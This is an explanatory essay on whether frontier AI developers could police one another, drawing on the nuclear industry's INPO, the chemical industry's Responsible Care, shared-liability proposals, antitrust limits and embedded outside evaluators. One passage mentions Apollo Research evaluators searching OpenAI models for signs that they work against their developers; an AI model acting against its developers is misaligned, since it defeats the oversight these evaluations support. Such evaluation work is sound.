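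The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance. In 1979, insurance against damage to a plant covered only up to $200 million, according to Marsh's *5 Lessons from the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*. The following year the industry set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges lower premiums to plants with better INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none had ever tried.

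INPO showed its power at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors had reported serious problems there since 1984, including workers asleep on the job, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

### What does the safety record prove?

The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since INPO began work. The oil spill commission also reported that emergency shutdowns had become far less common and that the radiation accident rate had fallen to about a sixth of its 1980s level. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

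The absence of a second meltdown is weaker evidence of INPO's effectiveness than it seems. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979. If each had a 1-in-4,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would still be a 37% chance of none in that time. The industry has told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that no member of the public had been injured by radiation from a commercial plant in more than 50 years, but about 20 of those years came before INPO existed.

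Shutdowns and radiation exposure are common enough to show a real improvement, but INPO was not the only possible cause. Three Mile Island also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. INPO and the NRC also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, after years of inspections by both bodies, workers there found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised both bodies for inspecting some plants too leniently, and questions whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

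INPO's work probably saves its members money as well. Its 2010 budget of $99 million came to just under $1 million per reactor, and an INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Preventing one shutdown per reactor every ten years would roughly cover the dues. AI safety measures may not pay for themselves as easily, especially if they mainly delay a product.

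### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the chemical industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. It contained more than 100 recommended practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

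King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies in the programme started out dirtier than non-members and, in the main analysis, improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but members did not improve faster in either analysis.

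Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme could have looked successful to anyone who did not compare members with non-members. King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined for the reputation and did little to earn it. Membership made careful and careless companies look alike, which took pressure off the careless ones. A trade association can also protect its industry's reputation through public relations, without making anything safer.

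The study measured routine pollution, so it can't show whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely. It may also understate the programme's effect if members reported their emissions more honestly. The industry later replaced the codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

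Both industries had a reputation to protect, so a shared reputation alone does not make self-policing work, though it may prompt companies to try it. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, found that trade associations imposed them only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. King and Lenox think INPO did better because it had fewer members, who competed less, and because the NRC could punish a company that ignored INPO.

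| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Number of firms | 26 utilities | About 180 members | About half a dozen in the United States, plus Chinese rivals |
| Competition | Limited by regulation | Strong | Very strong |
| Regulator in reserve | NRC can close a plant | Environmental regulators, with no role in checking the codes | State attorneys general, who can impose modest fines |
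| Penalties from peers or insurers | Higher premiums and pressure on executives | Expulsion, never used | None |

AI developers clearly meet only the condition about numbers. The Hugging Face break-in led to demands for rules on the whole industry, but it does not seem to have frightened investors. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reported afterwards that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of $1 trillion or more. A small accident at one developer might even help a rival that customers consider safer. Developers would have more reason to police one another if they thought one company's disaster could shut them all down.

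The nuclear industry also shows how the conditions for self-policing can weaken. According to Camacho, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The NRC's chair has also defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. Self-policing can therefore be used to justify weakening the regulator, even when it works partly because that regulator is strong.

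### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

A law could give developers a shared financial interest even if they don't share a reputation. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other developers should pay the rest. Riskier companies would owe more, based on measures such as their computing power and AI revenue.

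Suppose five developers are each worth $100 billion, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing a $400 billion catastrophe. A new safety tool would halve the risk for all of them. Under ordinary liability, no company can lose more than its own $100 billion, so the tool would reduce each developer's expected liability by $50 million a year, or $250 million for all five. Under Friedman's scheme, the other four would have to pay the remaining $300 billion, or $75 billion each. The tool would then reduce each developer's expected liability by $200 million a year, or $1 billion for all five, which equals the expected savings to society. If the tool cost $500 million a year, the developers would have reason to fund it together only under Friedman's scheme.

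Friedman's simplest answer to moral hazard is to have the other companies pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. In the example, that company would still lose its whole $100 billion, so it would have no less reason to be careful than before. He also considers having the others pay earlier, because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up with someone more reckless.

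The scheme has other problems. A catastrophe would probably reduce the value of every AI company, leaving less money to compensate victims. Friedman concedes that the scheme would do little if courts rarely found developers liable. A developer can also put pressure on a careless rival only if it knows what the rival is doing, and competitors try to hide that from each other. Shared liability would therefore work much better alongside a body like INPO that could inspect every developer. Established companies might also use their shared exposure as a reason to keep newcomers out.

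### An industry body, or a cartel?

Developers have taken some steps towards such a body. In 2023 several of them founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. In September 2026 the two companies were discussing safety with Google DeepMind and were reportedly working on an industry standards body (Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*).

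The oil spill commission advised drilling companies to make their safety institute independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, because that group had a long record of opposing safety rules. The same advice applies to AI developers, who also lobby on the rules that a standards body would affect.

Competitors who cooperate risk breaking antitrust law. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* noted that this risk worries oil companies more than it worries regulated utilities, and AI developers are more like the oil companies. The risk depends largely on what they agree to do. Developers can warn each other about a new way to steal model weights and still compete on price and quality. But if they agree to delay their next models, customers get less, and a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output even if its purpose was safety. Holland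 & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that existing legal protections would only partly cover such agreements.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies have asked the government for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that the largest companies want protection from competition. Other current and former officials also doubt that safety work needs an exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A precedent for their view is a 2014 government statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law.

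A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyberattacks or biological threats. By September it had reportedly become part of the annual defense bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The narrower approach seems better because other developers most need information about threats, which gives them little help in fixing prices or output.

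Companies can also collude to be less safe. European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to clean them any better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic. AI developers who wrote a common standard could make a similar agreement, and outsiders would struggle to detect it if the discussions were secret.

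### Evaluators inside the companies

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know what a company is doing but don't belong to the industry. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. This access could keep outsiders informed, but it wouldn't by itself let them impose penalties.

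Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its business partner, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic will pay for the work (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from the nonprofit METR laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk staff have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. On paper, this is more open than INPO's practice of keeping its grades from the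 public. No other evaluator has this much freedom, and some still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's promise. The agreements are for short pilot projects. For example, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will study a single large training run, less than it had asked for.

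Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Trade secrets are another difficulty. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says the talks included a proposal to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. That would protect secrets, but INPO's inspectors are useful partly because they come from other plants and carry good ideas between them. Funding is another difference. Utilities pay INPO according to how many reactors they own, so a plant can't choose a more lenient inspector or stop paying one it dislikes. AI developers could pay into a common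 fund on similar terms and let an independent board choose the evaluators.

A bad grade from INPO raises a utility's insurance premium and brings pressure from other chief executives, whereas a bad report from an embedded evaluator would, for now, bring mainly bad publicity. Such a report might have more effect in states that require developers to follow their own safety plans, because an attorney general could use a published finding as evidence of a violation. But according to Mowshowitz, none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.
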